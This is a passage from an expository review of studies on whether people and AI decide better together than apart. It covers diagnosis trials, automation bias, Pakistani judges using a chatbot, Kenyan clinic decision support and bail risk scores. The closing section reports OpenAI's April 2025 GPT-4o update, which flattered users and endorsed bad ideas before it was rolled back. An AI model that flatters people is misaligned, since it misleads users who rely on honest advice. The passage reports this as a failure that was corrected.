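This beats the model without anyone having to judge its advice, but it requires a second opinion on 26 claims. However, people's errors are not independent of each other or of the AI's. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, the second person sided with the AI in 71 per cent of disagreements where the AI was right, and against it in only 47 per cent of those where it was wrong. At these rates the example gives 88.5, which is worse than the model alone. People who received advice directly did worse still, because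 they accepted correct advice that contradicted them only 34 per cent of the time, although they resisted wrong advice 80 per cent of the time. Those rates would give 84.5.

Keeping the judgements separate also has a drawback. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) points out that a person who commits to a judgement before seeing advice may contribute information that the advice would have suppressed, but that early advice can also supply knowledge the person lacks.

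### What complementarity is evidence of

The calculations so far depend on each case having a right answer. In clinical studies that answer may come from a consensus of experts, so a clinician who sees something the experts missed is counted as wrong. In the Polish disability assessments, physicians and psychologists disagreed about which question the law required them to answer. Suppose the official wrongly overrides the model on 7 claims, but under a different reading of the law she was right on 2 of them. Under that reading, the model's score falls from 90 to 88 and the joint score rises from 89 to 91, so whether she appears to improve on the model depends on which reading the office adopts.

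The philosophers Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that complementarity can be measured only after the right answers are known, so an official can't use it to decide whether to trust the model on the claim in front of her. But they argue that a record of complementarity is evidence that the joint process is reliable, which gives a patient or a regulator some reason to accept the next decision that process produces. An update to the model, for instance, can undermine that evidence.

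Ferrario and colleagues argue that complementarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. It isn't necessary because a perfect model is reliable even though nobody can improve on it. It isn't sufficient because a person and a model that are each right 40 per cent of the time may reach 45 per cent together and still be useless. They therefore also ask for evidence that the target is the right one, that users are competent and that someone monitors the results. This is sensible, but they don't say how much weight each kind of evidence should have.

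A small record is weak evidence. The official who scored 93 made nine overrides, six of them right. If each override had an even chance of being right, she would still get at least six right about one time in four. The gain may also not justify the resources used in the interaction, so Ferrario and colleagues propose subtracting those resources from the gain, at a rate each institution sets. If the review takes ten minutes a claim, each of the three additional right decisions takes more than five hours of review.

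## Experiments with people and AI working together

Researchers have run hundreds of experiments comparing people who have an AI's help with people who don't, and on average the help improves results. In most of these experiments, though, they didn't measure the AI's performance alone, so the results can't show whether a person and an AI together do better than the AI by itself.

### Two pooled analyses

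*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only experiments that reported results for people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Most of the AI systems were older programs that classify or predict, not language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) covered experiments on generative AI, which produces text or images, and also included those that had not tested the AI alone.

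The experiments scored performance in different ways, so the researchers converted every result to a common scale, Hedges' *g*:

g = J × (average score of the pair − average score of the baseline) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores vary. *J* corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences, and is close to 1 (about 0.98 for two groups of 20).

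Suppose officials working alone decide an average of 80 claims in 100 correctly, with a standard deviation of 5. A *g* of 0.64 means that officials with AI average about 83. If scores follow a bell curve, the average official with AI does better than about 74 per cent of officials without it. With a standard deviation of 10, the same improvement would give a *g* of about 0.3, so *g* does not measure how many errors the AI prevented.

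| | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pair compared with people alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Number of results | 370 | 1,955 |
| Pair compared with the better party alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Number of results | 370 | 171 |

(The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals. Many experiments contributed several results.)

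Both analyses found augmentation but no complementarity on average. An organisation that cared only about scores would have done better to let the stronger party work alone. The loss looks larger in the update, but the intervals overlap, and the estimate shrinks to −0.20 without eight unusual experiments. The estimate also rests on only 54 of the 451 experiments, and researchers who test the AI alone may choose different tasks from researchers who don't. The update is good evidence that the loss persists with generative AI, but it doesn't reliably show that the loss has grown.

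The gain over people alone is probably somewhat overstated. In both analyses, smaller experiments reported larger gains, as happens when small experiments with disappointing results go unpublished. There was no clear sign of this in the comparison with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

Results also varied widely between experiments. Sampling error explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in how human-AI pairs compared with the better of the two working alone in the 2024 analysis, and about 6 per cent in the update. The rest reflects real differences between the experiments, so an office can't predict its own results from the average.

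Language models did most of the work on the update. GPT-6.1 Sol screened the titles and abstracts of 15,495 papers and passed 2,403. GPT-6 Astra read the full papers it could find, accepted 420 and extracted their data. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, and had Claude Fable 5.1, a model from another company, check another 30. Claude agreed with 90 per cent of the screening decisions and 83 per cent of the decisions about full papers, and found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes it checked.

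If one paper in ten contained a wrong figure, there would be only a 4 per cent chance that a random sample of 30 included no such paper. Frequent errors are therefore unlikely, assuming Claude would have noticed any in the sample. Vaccaro and colleagues concede that models from different developers may make similar mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found on exam questions.

### Who is better alone

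In the 2024 analysis, people and AI working together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

Experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, which Vaccaro and colleagues use as an illustration, show both outcomes. The interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy were the same in each task. The estimates in the last two columns assume that people's errors were independent of the AI's and that people never abandoned a right answer when the AI gave the same one.

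| Task | People | AI | Together | Disagreements settled correctly | If people had always followed the better party |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | about 60% | about 69% |
| Classifying bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | about 86% | about 61% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, and the estimates support this. The loss on hotel reviews arose partly because a stronger AI gives people more correct advice to reject. But people also seem to have been much worse at telling which answer was right for hotel reviews than for birds, where they knew enough to use the AI's advice selectively.

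If this pattern holds generally, an office can lose complementarity without changing its procedures. Its staff may improve on the decisions of the first model it buys but make the decisions of a later, better model worse, even though they are as competent as before and still decide better with AI than without it.

The kind of task mattered too. Pairs did worse than the better of the two working alone on tasks that required a choice between fixed options (−0.27). They seemed to do better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text (0.19), but that figure is based on 34 results and the true effect could be zero. Deciding a claim or sentencing a defendant is more like choosing between fixed options.

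In more than 95 per cent of the human–AI systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision. The alternative is to divide the task in advance. For example, an AI could extract the dates from a claim file while an official judges whether the excuse for a late application is reasonable. Only three of the early experiments did this, too few to show an effect. In the update, experiments with some division of labour had better results against both baselines. The researchers treat this finding as exploratory because they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and because experiments that divide the work may also differ from the others in other ways.

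### Learning when to trust the AI

Developers often add explanations to an AI's advice to help people judge it. In the 2024 analysis, explanations made no significant difference. A 2026 reanalysis by Berger, Burton and colleagues, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, suggests that this is because people can learn which explanations to trust only if they find out afterwards whether the AI was right.

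A re-examination of the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis found that the typical study gave people about 30 cases in one session, without practice and without revealing the right answers. Only ten papers included groups that received feedback. With feedback, human-AI pairs did slightly better than the better of the two working alone (effect size 0.12), and without it they did slightly worse (−0.17), but neither figure was clearly different from zero.

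Feedback made a larger difference when the AI explained its answers. Pairs with both explanations and feedback had a *g* of 0.30, compared with −0.31 for pairs with explanations alone. When the AI gave no explanation, feedback made no detectable difference.

These comparisons are between studies, since no study in the set gave feedback to only some of its participants. The figure of 0.30 comes from only 24 results, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. The proposal is still plausible, because in the three studies for which Berger and colleagues had records of every case, participants gradually learned to side with a better AI, but only if they had informative signals about its accuracy.

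Unlike experimenters, many institutions can't reveal the right answer after every case. A board that refuses a disability benefit, for example, may hear nothing more about the applicant. Reviewers in such jobs could practise on old cases whose outcomes are known, but these studies didn't test whether skill gained that way carries over to new cases.

### Combining diagnoses by formula

An institution can also use a formula to combine human and AI answers, so that nobody has to decide whether to trust the AI. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, using 2,133 written case descriptions from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis. They had 40,762 answers from doctors, more than half of whom were still in training. They gave the same cases to Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0,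 Llama 2 70B, Mistral Large and GPT-4, all since replaced, and asked each model to rank its five most probable diagnoses.

A program first matched different names for the same disease. It then gave each diagnosis a score from every doctor or model that had listed it:

score = weight ÷ rank

The weights reflected accuracy on a separate fifth of the cases. Each model had its own weight, but the doctors shared one because many had answered too few cases to be weighted individually. The diagnosis with the highest total score came first in the combined list.

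Suppose a doctor has a weight of 1, one model a weight of 1.2 and another a weight of 0.8.

| Diagnosis | Doctor | Model 1 | Model 2 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pulmonary embolism | 1st: 1.00 | 2nd: 0.60 | 3rd: 0.27 | 1.87 |
| Heart failure | – | 1st: 1.20 | – | 1.20 |
| Pneumonia | 2nd: 0.50 | – | 2nd: 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Asthma | – | – | 1st: 0.80 | 0.80 |

Pulmonary embolism wins although both models ranked something else first, because their first choices differed.

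Four of the five models beat the average doctor. Adding a single doctor's answer still improved every model's accuracy, and adding a model improved the accuracy of individual doctors and nearly every group of doctors. Groups that combined doctors and models were the most accurate overall.

To find out why, Zöller and colleagues counted how often doctors and models missed the same diagnoses. Individual doctors failed to list the right diagnosis in 49 per cent of cases, and the models in 34 to 54 per cent, depending on the model. A doctor had listed the right diagnosis in 30 to 38 per cent of the cases a model missed, usually in first place, and a model had listed it in 31 to 51 per cent of the cases a doctor missed.

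By these figures, a doctor and the best model both missed the diagnosis in about 24 per cent of cases. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed it in about 17 per cent. The correlation between their errors was therefore roughly 0.3, low enough that combining their diagnoses could still improve accuracy considerably.

The researchers also compared the wrong answers that people and models gave. When two models both put a wrong diagnosis first, they chose the same one more often than a doctor and a model did. A doctor's answer therefore added more variety than another model's would have. Variety helps a great deal in diagnosis because there are tens of thousands of disorders, so wrong answers are spread across many of them while right answers agree. A decision to grant or refuse a benefit has only one wrong answer, so everyone who errs gives the same answer, and the formula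 would probably help less.

The gains may also be smaller in a hospital. Zöller and colleagues consider them an upper limit, because the platform's editors choose instructive cases and may leave out very common and very rare ones. Adding doctors helped the best model least, which suggests that today's stronger models would gain less from the same doctors.

### Doctors who consult a model

The results are less impressive when doctors read a model's advice and decide for themselves. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Ethan Goh and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with their usual reference sources, and half of them could also consult GPT-4. The typical score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the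 doctors who did not have it.

*AI CONSILIUM* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026), which tests models as sources of second medical opinions, summarises this trial and two later ones. In 2025, Goh and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved doctors' decisions about managing patients, but doctors using it took longer and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. In 2026, Everett and colleagues had the AI give either the first or the second opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but neither was clearly better than the AI alone.

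In all three trials, the doctors had access to a model at least as good as they were, so they could have matched it by adopting its answers. The more often a model is wrong, the more doctors would lose by adopting its every answer, and a fourth trial tested this directly.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Each doctor diagnosed six cases and could read recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73 per cent, and the others scored 85 per cent. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, accuracy on those cases was more than 20 percentage points lower.

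The training evidently didn't fully protect the doctors. But the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice was worse than no advice. Some of the difference may have arisen because these doctors didn't get three correct recommendations that helped the other group. An earlier experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, which Bokov and colleagues also describe, did find that clinicians became less accurate when given systematically biased recommendations. Pictures that explained the AI's reasoning did not prevent this.

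### Citations that make wrong answers convincing

A model can cite its sources so that doctors can check its answers against them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied how doctors use such citations. They built a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports until it judges that it has found enough, then answers with links to its sources. The language model in the experiment was Llama 4 Scout.

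Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question on their own. They then saw the AI system's answer and its sources, rated whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

The published counts are enough to work out most of the eight reliance patterns and the system's own accuracy on the same questions, which was 87.5 per cent.

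| Doctor first | System | Cases | Doctor right at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
| Total | | 736 | 608 |

The doctors corrected the system's errors in 31 cases but wrongly overrode it in 61, so they did better with the system than without it, but worse than the system alone (augmentation without complementarity). A better result was possible, because at least one of the doctor and the system was right in 94 per cent of cases. The system was more accurate than the doctors, so to match it they needed to be about 3.6 times as likely to keep a right answer as a wrong one when they disagreed with it. They kept 65 per cent of their right answers and 36 per cent of their wrong ones, a ratio of 1.8.

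Citations strongly affected these choices. The next table covers the cases in which either the doctor or the system was right, but not both.

| | At least one source seemed to support the system | No source seemed to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System right: doctor switched to its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| System wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

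Chanda and colleagues emphasise the bottom left cell, where doctors gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when a source seemed to support a wrong one. A citation can be relevant and accurate without settling the question, for instance if it describes the usual treatment for a disease the patient doesn't have.

The larger loss is in the right-hand column, where the system was right in 50 of the 75 disagreements and doctors rejected 33 of those correct answers. They also rejected nearly all the wrong answers that lacked support, but following the system every time would have given them 50 right answers instead of 40. This doesn't establish that they should have followed it, because the count treats all errors alike and some errors in medicine do far more harm than others.

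The experiment does not prove that citations caused the changes. A doctor who already disagreed with an answer may have been less willing to see support for it. The questions also came from public exams, which may have been in the model's training data. With GPT-5, the same system scored 93 per cent on a larger set of these questions, so doctors as accurate as those in the experiment would have had fewer errors to catch.

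### Better estimates and more wrong decisions

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathologists estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images belonged to a tumour. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task with the help of an AI program that detects and counts cells (not a language model). The program was seriously wrong on about half of the images. The pathologists moved about halfway towards its estimates and became more accurate on average, but they also changed some correct decisions to wrong ones.

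With the program's help, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had ten seconds per image. But the decision that follows often depends on a threshold, such as the minimum of 25 per cent tumour cells that one genetic test needs. The program's advice led experts to move 29 of 560 estimates from the wrong side of 25 per cent to the correct side, and 38 from the correct side to the wrong one.

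Both results can be true. Suppose the true figure is 30 per cent and an expert first estimates 50. She is off by 20 points but on the right side of the threshold. If the program estimates 10 and she lowers her estimate to 24, her error shrinks to 6 points but her decision becomes wrong. An institution that checks only the average error would miss the wrong decision.

The researchers report the 38 cases as an automation bias rate of 7 per cent. Rates like this are hard to compare because they depend on the denominator. In the dermatology experiment, doctors gave up a right answer after wrong advice in 17 cases, which is 2 per cent of all their decisions but 35 per cent of the 48 in which it could have happened. A hospital can use the first figure to estimate how many such errors to expect. The second measures how well its doctors resist bad advice, and it would stay the same if the AI made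 fewer mistakes.

Some of the 38 reversals might have happened without the program. Experts often change their minds when they judge the same case twice, as the fingerprint examiners did, and no group repeated the task without help. The time limit did not make reversals more frequent, but it made the errors larger. The experts' final estimates in these cases were off by an average of 28 points with the time limit and 19 points without it.

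### A team that beat both parties

Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, found clear complementarity between people and AI in a classroom game about ordering stock. Players managed one product at a time, using real sales data from the clothing company H&M. In each period they saw the product description, the date, their stock and past demand, and chose how much to order. They paid to store unsold stock and lost customers when they ran out. Orders could arrive late or not at all.

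A standard algorithm recommended an order based on past demand. A language model could see this recommendation and depart from it, with written reasons. The researchers had tested this arrangement without people on 1,320 versions of the game, mainly with Gemini 3 Flash, and found that the model and the algorithm together did better than either alone.

In the classroom, 69 people played up to three games, each under a different arrangement. The score is the profit as a share of what a player would earn by serving every customer with no stock ever left over.

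| Who decides | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Algorithm alone | 0.376 |
| Person, advised by the algorithm | 0.466 |
| Language model, advised by the algorithm | 0.482 |
| Language model, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| Person, advised by the algorithm and the language model | 0.534 |

People who had both kinds of advice scored 11 per cent higher than the best automated method and 15 per cent higher than people who had only the algorithm's advice. The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance, and the differences were too large to be explained by chance.

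Baek and colleagues estimate that at least 30 to 60 per cent of players, depending on the game, do better with the model's help than either they or the model would alone. The group average could exceed both the model's score and the average of people alone even if nobody gained from collaboration, because weak players might copy the model while strong players ignore it. The researchers therefore compared the whole spread of scores in the groups with and without help. Suppose that 70 per cent of people with help exceed some score higher than the model's own, and only 30 per cent of people without help do. Because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, at least 40 per cent of people must be able to exceed that score only with help.

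Several features of the game may explain why this team succeeded where the doctors did not. The people and the model were almost equally good, so neither had many more chances than the other to reject correct advice. They also failed in different ways. According to the researchers, people stepped in when the model's reasoning broke down, for example when it failed to detect that an order had been lost. Without people, the model also kept nearly the same amount of surplus stock whether running out was expensive or cheap, a weakness that a player could notice.

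Players also received explanations and feedback, which Berger and colleagues consider the most useful combination. They read the model's reasons before ordering and soon saw how much customers had wanted and which deliveries had come. Because an order is a quantity, a player who half believed the model could order an amount between its figure and their own, which a doctor choosing between two diagnoses can't do.

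The experiment doesn't show which of these features mattered, because the researchers varied only the arrangement. Adding a person was not enough to improve the result. When the model placed the orders and people could only send it guidance every four periods, the result was no better than when the model worked alone. The players were volunteers with nothing at stake, and the three games involved three products, so results in a real warehouse could differ.

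### When people absorb a model's bias

These experiments took each person about an hour at most, or two short sessions. In a longer collaboration, the person's own judgement may change. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot (2024) studied this in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. They briefly showed people groups of twelve faces and asked whether the faces were on average more happy or more sad. People answered "sad" about 53 per cent of the time, when the right figure was 50. The researchers then trained a small neural network on these answers, and it exaggerated the bias, answering "sad" about 65 per cent of the time.

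A new group of people then did the task with the network as a partner. On each trial they gave their own answer first, then saw the network's and could change theirs. Over the experiment, their first answers moved from about 50 per cent "sad" to about 56 per cent. People who worked with another person did not develop this bias. In another experiment, people judged the direction of moving dots, and those who worked with an accurate algorithm became more accurate, so learning from a partner can make people's judgements better or worse.

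The finding shows a limit of having reviewers answer before they see the AI's advice. This safeguard works within a single case, but the participants' first answers still showed the bias they had picked up from earlier cases. A reviewer who answers first may therefore still be repeating the model's bias.

The tasks were simple, the network was not a language model, and professionals with years of experience may be harder to influence. Spiro found no clear shift of this kind among Metaculus forecasters. But an official who reads a more accurate model's recommendation on every claim has more reason to learn from it. If she does, she may become more accurate but less useful as a reviewer, because she will catch fewer of the model's errors.

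## Field trials and deployed systems

In laboratory experiments, researchers know the right answers and mistakes harm nobody. In courts and clinics, decisions have real consequences and the right answer is seldom known, so field trials rely on substitutes such as appeals, reviewers' opinions of the paperwork, or patients' reports of how they feel. Recent trials in Pakistan and Kenya also had no group in which the AI decided alone, so they can show that people do better with AI than without it (augmentation), but not that people and AI together do better than either alone (complementarity).

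### A chatbot for Pakistan's judges

Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and its courts have a backlog of 2.26 million cases. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a field trial with 1,559 trial judges, about half of the country's total. The researchers built JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models, which answers judges' questions but leaves the decisions to them. For each question, a search program picks ten passages from about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes, and the chatbot cites them in footnotes to its answer.

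The researchers randomly assigned the judges to three groups. The last two columns show how much more each of the other groups used the chatbot than the control group, which had no access.

| Judges | Chatbot | Training | Logins per judge | Prompts per judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,197 | Yes | Six lectures and exercises on using JudgeGPT | +56 | +212 |
| 180 | Yes | General course on technology and law | +10 | +25 |
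| 182 | No | The same general court technology course | – | – |

Pakistan publishes the number of resolved cases by district, not by judge. The researchers therefore compared 118 districts by the share of their judges who received the chatbot and the targeted training in the first wave, in March 2024. They estimate that courts in a district with the median share, about 20 per cent, resolved 1,848 more cases a year, or 6.3 per cent of the average district's 29,200.

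This estimate is less certain than the size of the trial suggests. The chatbot was randomly assigned among volunteers, but the number of volunteers in each district was not random, so districts with many trained judges may also have had keener judges. However, these districts had not been improving faster than others before 2024, and the result held when the researchers left out any one region. The effect is also surprisingly large. If the whole gain came from the trained fifth of the judges, each of them must have resolved about 32 per cent more cases, yet they logged in only about three times a fortnight and did not report longer hours of research or administration. The court figures also cover only one year with the chatbot.

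### Appeals and the quality of decisions

Judges who decide faster may decide worse, so Mehmood and colleagues also counted appeals to other judges within the trial courts. Litigants appealed about 19 of every 1,000 resolved cases, and at median exposure the rate fell by less than 1 per cent. The fall is not statistically significant under the strictest corrections for testing several outcomes, but the figures are evidence against a large rise in appeals.

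An appeal is a weak sign of error because it depends partly on whether the loser can afford a lawyer, so wrong decisions may go unchallenged and right ones may be contested. Suppose that 10 per cent of decisions are wrong, and that losers appeal 5 per cent of the wrong decisions and 1.6 per cent of the right ones, which gives roughly the actual appeal rate. If the share of wrong decisions rose to 11 per cent, a district that resolves 31,000 cases would make 310 more mistakes a year but receive only about 11 more appeals, on top of about 600. The chatbot is partly meant to improve how judgments are written, and if that led even one in fifty would-be appellants to give up, the number of appeals would not rise at all.

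Counting reversals would be better than counting appeals, but higher courts in Pakistan often take years to decide, and they review only the decisions that someone challenges.

The researchers looked for earlier signs of quality in judgments submitted by 259 of the judges. GPT-5-mini chose the better of two judgments by the same judge, one from before the trial and one from after. It preferred the later one about 59 per cent of the time for judges with the chatbot and targeted training, and 42 per cent for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with GPT's choices almost as often as with each other (71 and 73 per cent). The difference between the groups is only weak evidence of an improvement, and GPT-5-mini may favour text that another GPT model helped to write, much as Goel and colleagues' model judges favoured models like themselves.

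The judgments showed no clear change in bias about women or in favour of Islam. But a judge's language doesn't always reveal bias. In the war-crimes appeal, judges did not mention their sympathy. A chatbot could therefore change who wins without changing how judgments describe anyone.

### Why training mattered in Pakistan

Before the trial, only about a quarter of the judges were familiar with language models. Judges who learned to use JudgeGPT used it far more than those who took the general course. They also asked it more often to improve or summarise a text and less often to answer open-ended legal questions. A judge can compare the chatbot's version of a text with the original. The chatbot is more likely to invent something when it answers an open question, and the judge may have to do the legal research herself to check the answer.

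Training did not stop judges from delegating the core of their work. In about a fifth of prompts across both groups with access, judges asked for a substantial part of the judgment, such as the right decision or the reasoning for it. In nearly three-fifths, they asked for information about law or procedure, and in the rest they had already decided what the text should say.

The trial doesn't show that training, rather than access to the chatbot, raised the number of resolved cases. The judges who received the chatbot with only the general course started in 2025, after the period covered by the court figures. The evidence for training therefore comes from how judges used the chatbot. The trial also didn't compare AI with no AI, because 55 per cent of the control group said afterwards that they often used generative AI.

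### A warning system in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical education and a year of supervised practice. In January 2025 Penda gave half of its officers AI Consult, a program that uses GPT-4o to check the patient's record as the officer fills it in. The program shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge but doesn't have to follow.

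*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared officers with and without the program over nearly 40,000 visits. Physicians who did not know which officers had the program rated the records of 5,666 visits, and a score of 1 or 2 out of 5 counted as an error. The error rates below are calculated from the published reductions and cover seven weeks from March 2025.

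| Error in | Without AI | With AI | Relative reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% |

The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error. When two of them rated the same visit, their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This makes the absolute error rates doubtful, but it can't easily explain the gap between the groups, because the physicians did not know which group each visit came from.

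A more serious weakness is that they saw only the written record. A program that reminds officers to write more down will improve the record even where it doesn't change the care. OpenAI, whose model the program uses, funded the study, and several of its employees were among the researchers.

Patients did not clearly benefit. When Penda phoned them eight days later, 3.8 per cent of those whose officer had the program were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others. Chance could explain this difference, and Penda had answers from fewer than 40 per cent of patients.

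As in Pakistan, giving people access to the program achieved little by itself. In the first month, officers with the program left a red signal unresolved in 35 to 40 per cent of visits, about the same rate as for colleagues who were not shown the signals. Penda then sped up the program, had respected colleagues coach the officers, and told each officer how they compared with the others. The unresolved share fell to 20 per cent, and the reduction in treatment errors grew from 4 to 13 per cent.

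The signals helped to locate errors, but a clinic could not rely on them alone. Physicians found treatment errors in 68 per cent of visits whose treatment signal ended on red, 54 per cent of those ending on yellow and 34 per cent of those ending on green.

### A trial that counted treatment failures

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested how AI Consult affected patient outcomes. They randomly assigned 103 officers in 16 Penda clinics to work with or without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that the patient came back with the same symptoms, unexpectedly needed emergency or more specialised care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

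Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The raw and adjusted figures differ in direction, probably because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic, for example, contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other.

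Physicians who reviewed 2,000 of the records again rated the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans more highly. Better plans could have left outcomes unchanged because 98 per cent of the patients in this trial had no treatment failure. Physicians in the earlier study found treatment errors in about half of the visits or more, yet few treatments failed in this trial, so most such errors must have been harmless or have done harm that two weeks of follow-up could not reveal. Untreated high blood pressure, for instance, may take years to cause a stroke.

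The trial could also have missed a real benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of failures, from 2 to 1 per cent. Detecting a modest difference in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. The officers in the comparison group may also have been unusually good. The trial began in the same network four days after the earlier study ended, so many of them had probably just spent weeks using the program. Officers who used it in that study had learned to avoid some of the mistakes that trigger a red signal.

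Officers in the trial often did not follow good advice. A panel of family physicians reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92 per cent of them entirely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4 per cent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed 20 per cent of the warnings fully, 57 per cent partly and 23 per cent not at all. The panel thought the officers' response was justified in only 28 per cent of cases. Automation bias, which the laboratory experiments had shown in doctors, was evidently not the main problem in this trial.

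The program did seem to cover its running costs. The model cost about 4 US cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. The benefit may be smaller in richer countries, where care is already better. According to the University of Birmingham's press release *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, the findings still need testing there.

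### Judges who override a risk score

Bail has a more definite outcome than most court decisions, because a defendant released before trial either returns to court or does not. The main studies of AI and bail concern statistical risk scores, not language models. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a program on New York City records to predict which defendants would fail to appear. They estimated that if judges had released people in order of predicted risk, failures to appear could have fallen by up to 25 per cent without jailing more people, or the number in jail could have fallen by up to 42 per cent without more failures to appear.

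In these simulations, the program made every decision. In practice, judges see a score and may override it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that about 90 per cent of the judges it studied did worse than the score when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better than the score.

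The successful judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the score did not include, and to react less strongly to striking events. The researchers call this evidence suggestive. It is consistent with the earlier finding that people improve on an AI's advice when they know something that helps them tell good advice from bad.

Overrides are hard to evaluate because a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date. Suppose a score recommends releasing 100 defendants, and a judge releases 80 of them and detains 20. Of the 80, eight fail to appear. Whether the judge was right to override the score depends on whether the other 20 would have appeared in court if released.

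| | Skilled overrides | Random overrides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failures among the 80 released | 8 | 8 |
| Failures there would have been among the 20 detained | 10 | 2 |
| Failures if the judge had released all 100 | 18 | 10 |

An audit of released defendants would find the same eight failures to appear in both cases. To distinguish between them, researchers use courts that assign defendants to judges more or less at random, so that strict and lenient judges receive similar defendants. If a lenient judge releases all 100 of her defendants and 18 fail to appear, the strict judge was probably detaining the right people. If only 10 fail to appear, the strict judge did little better than choosing at random. Real judges rarely release everyone, so researchers have to estimate the missing outcomes from how failures to appear change as judges become more lenient, and the results depend partly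 on the estimation method.

Other things also matter besides whether a defendant fails to appear. A judge may be sensible to release a slightly riskier defendant because the defendant has small children to look after, even though the decision counts as a mistake under this measure.

A court could in principle restrict overrides to the judges who make them well, but it would need many cases and this kind of analysis to identify them. Banning all overrides would be simpler and would prevent the other judges' mistakes, but it would also stop the best judges from using what they know.

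### Corrections that reach every copy

In April 2025, OpenAI changed every copy of a model twice within a few days. On 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI began restoring an earlier version on 28 April, and the rollback took about a day.

The company explained the fault in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025). It had made several changes to the training, including rewarding answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. Together, these changes probably weakened the part of the training that had limited flattery. The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but none of the tests used to approve the release measured flattery.

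The quick withdrawal supports Mullainathan's view that software is easier to correct than people, but this correction was unusually simple, because OpenAI had an earlier version to go back to. (It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT altogether in February 2026.)

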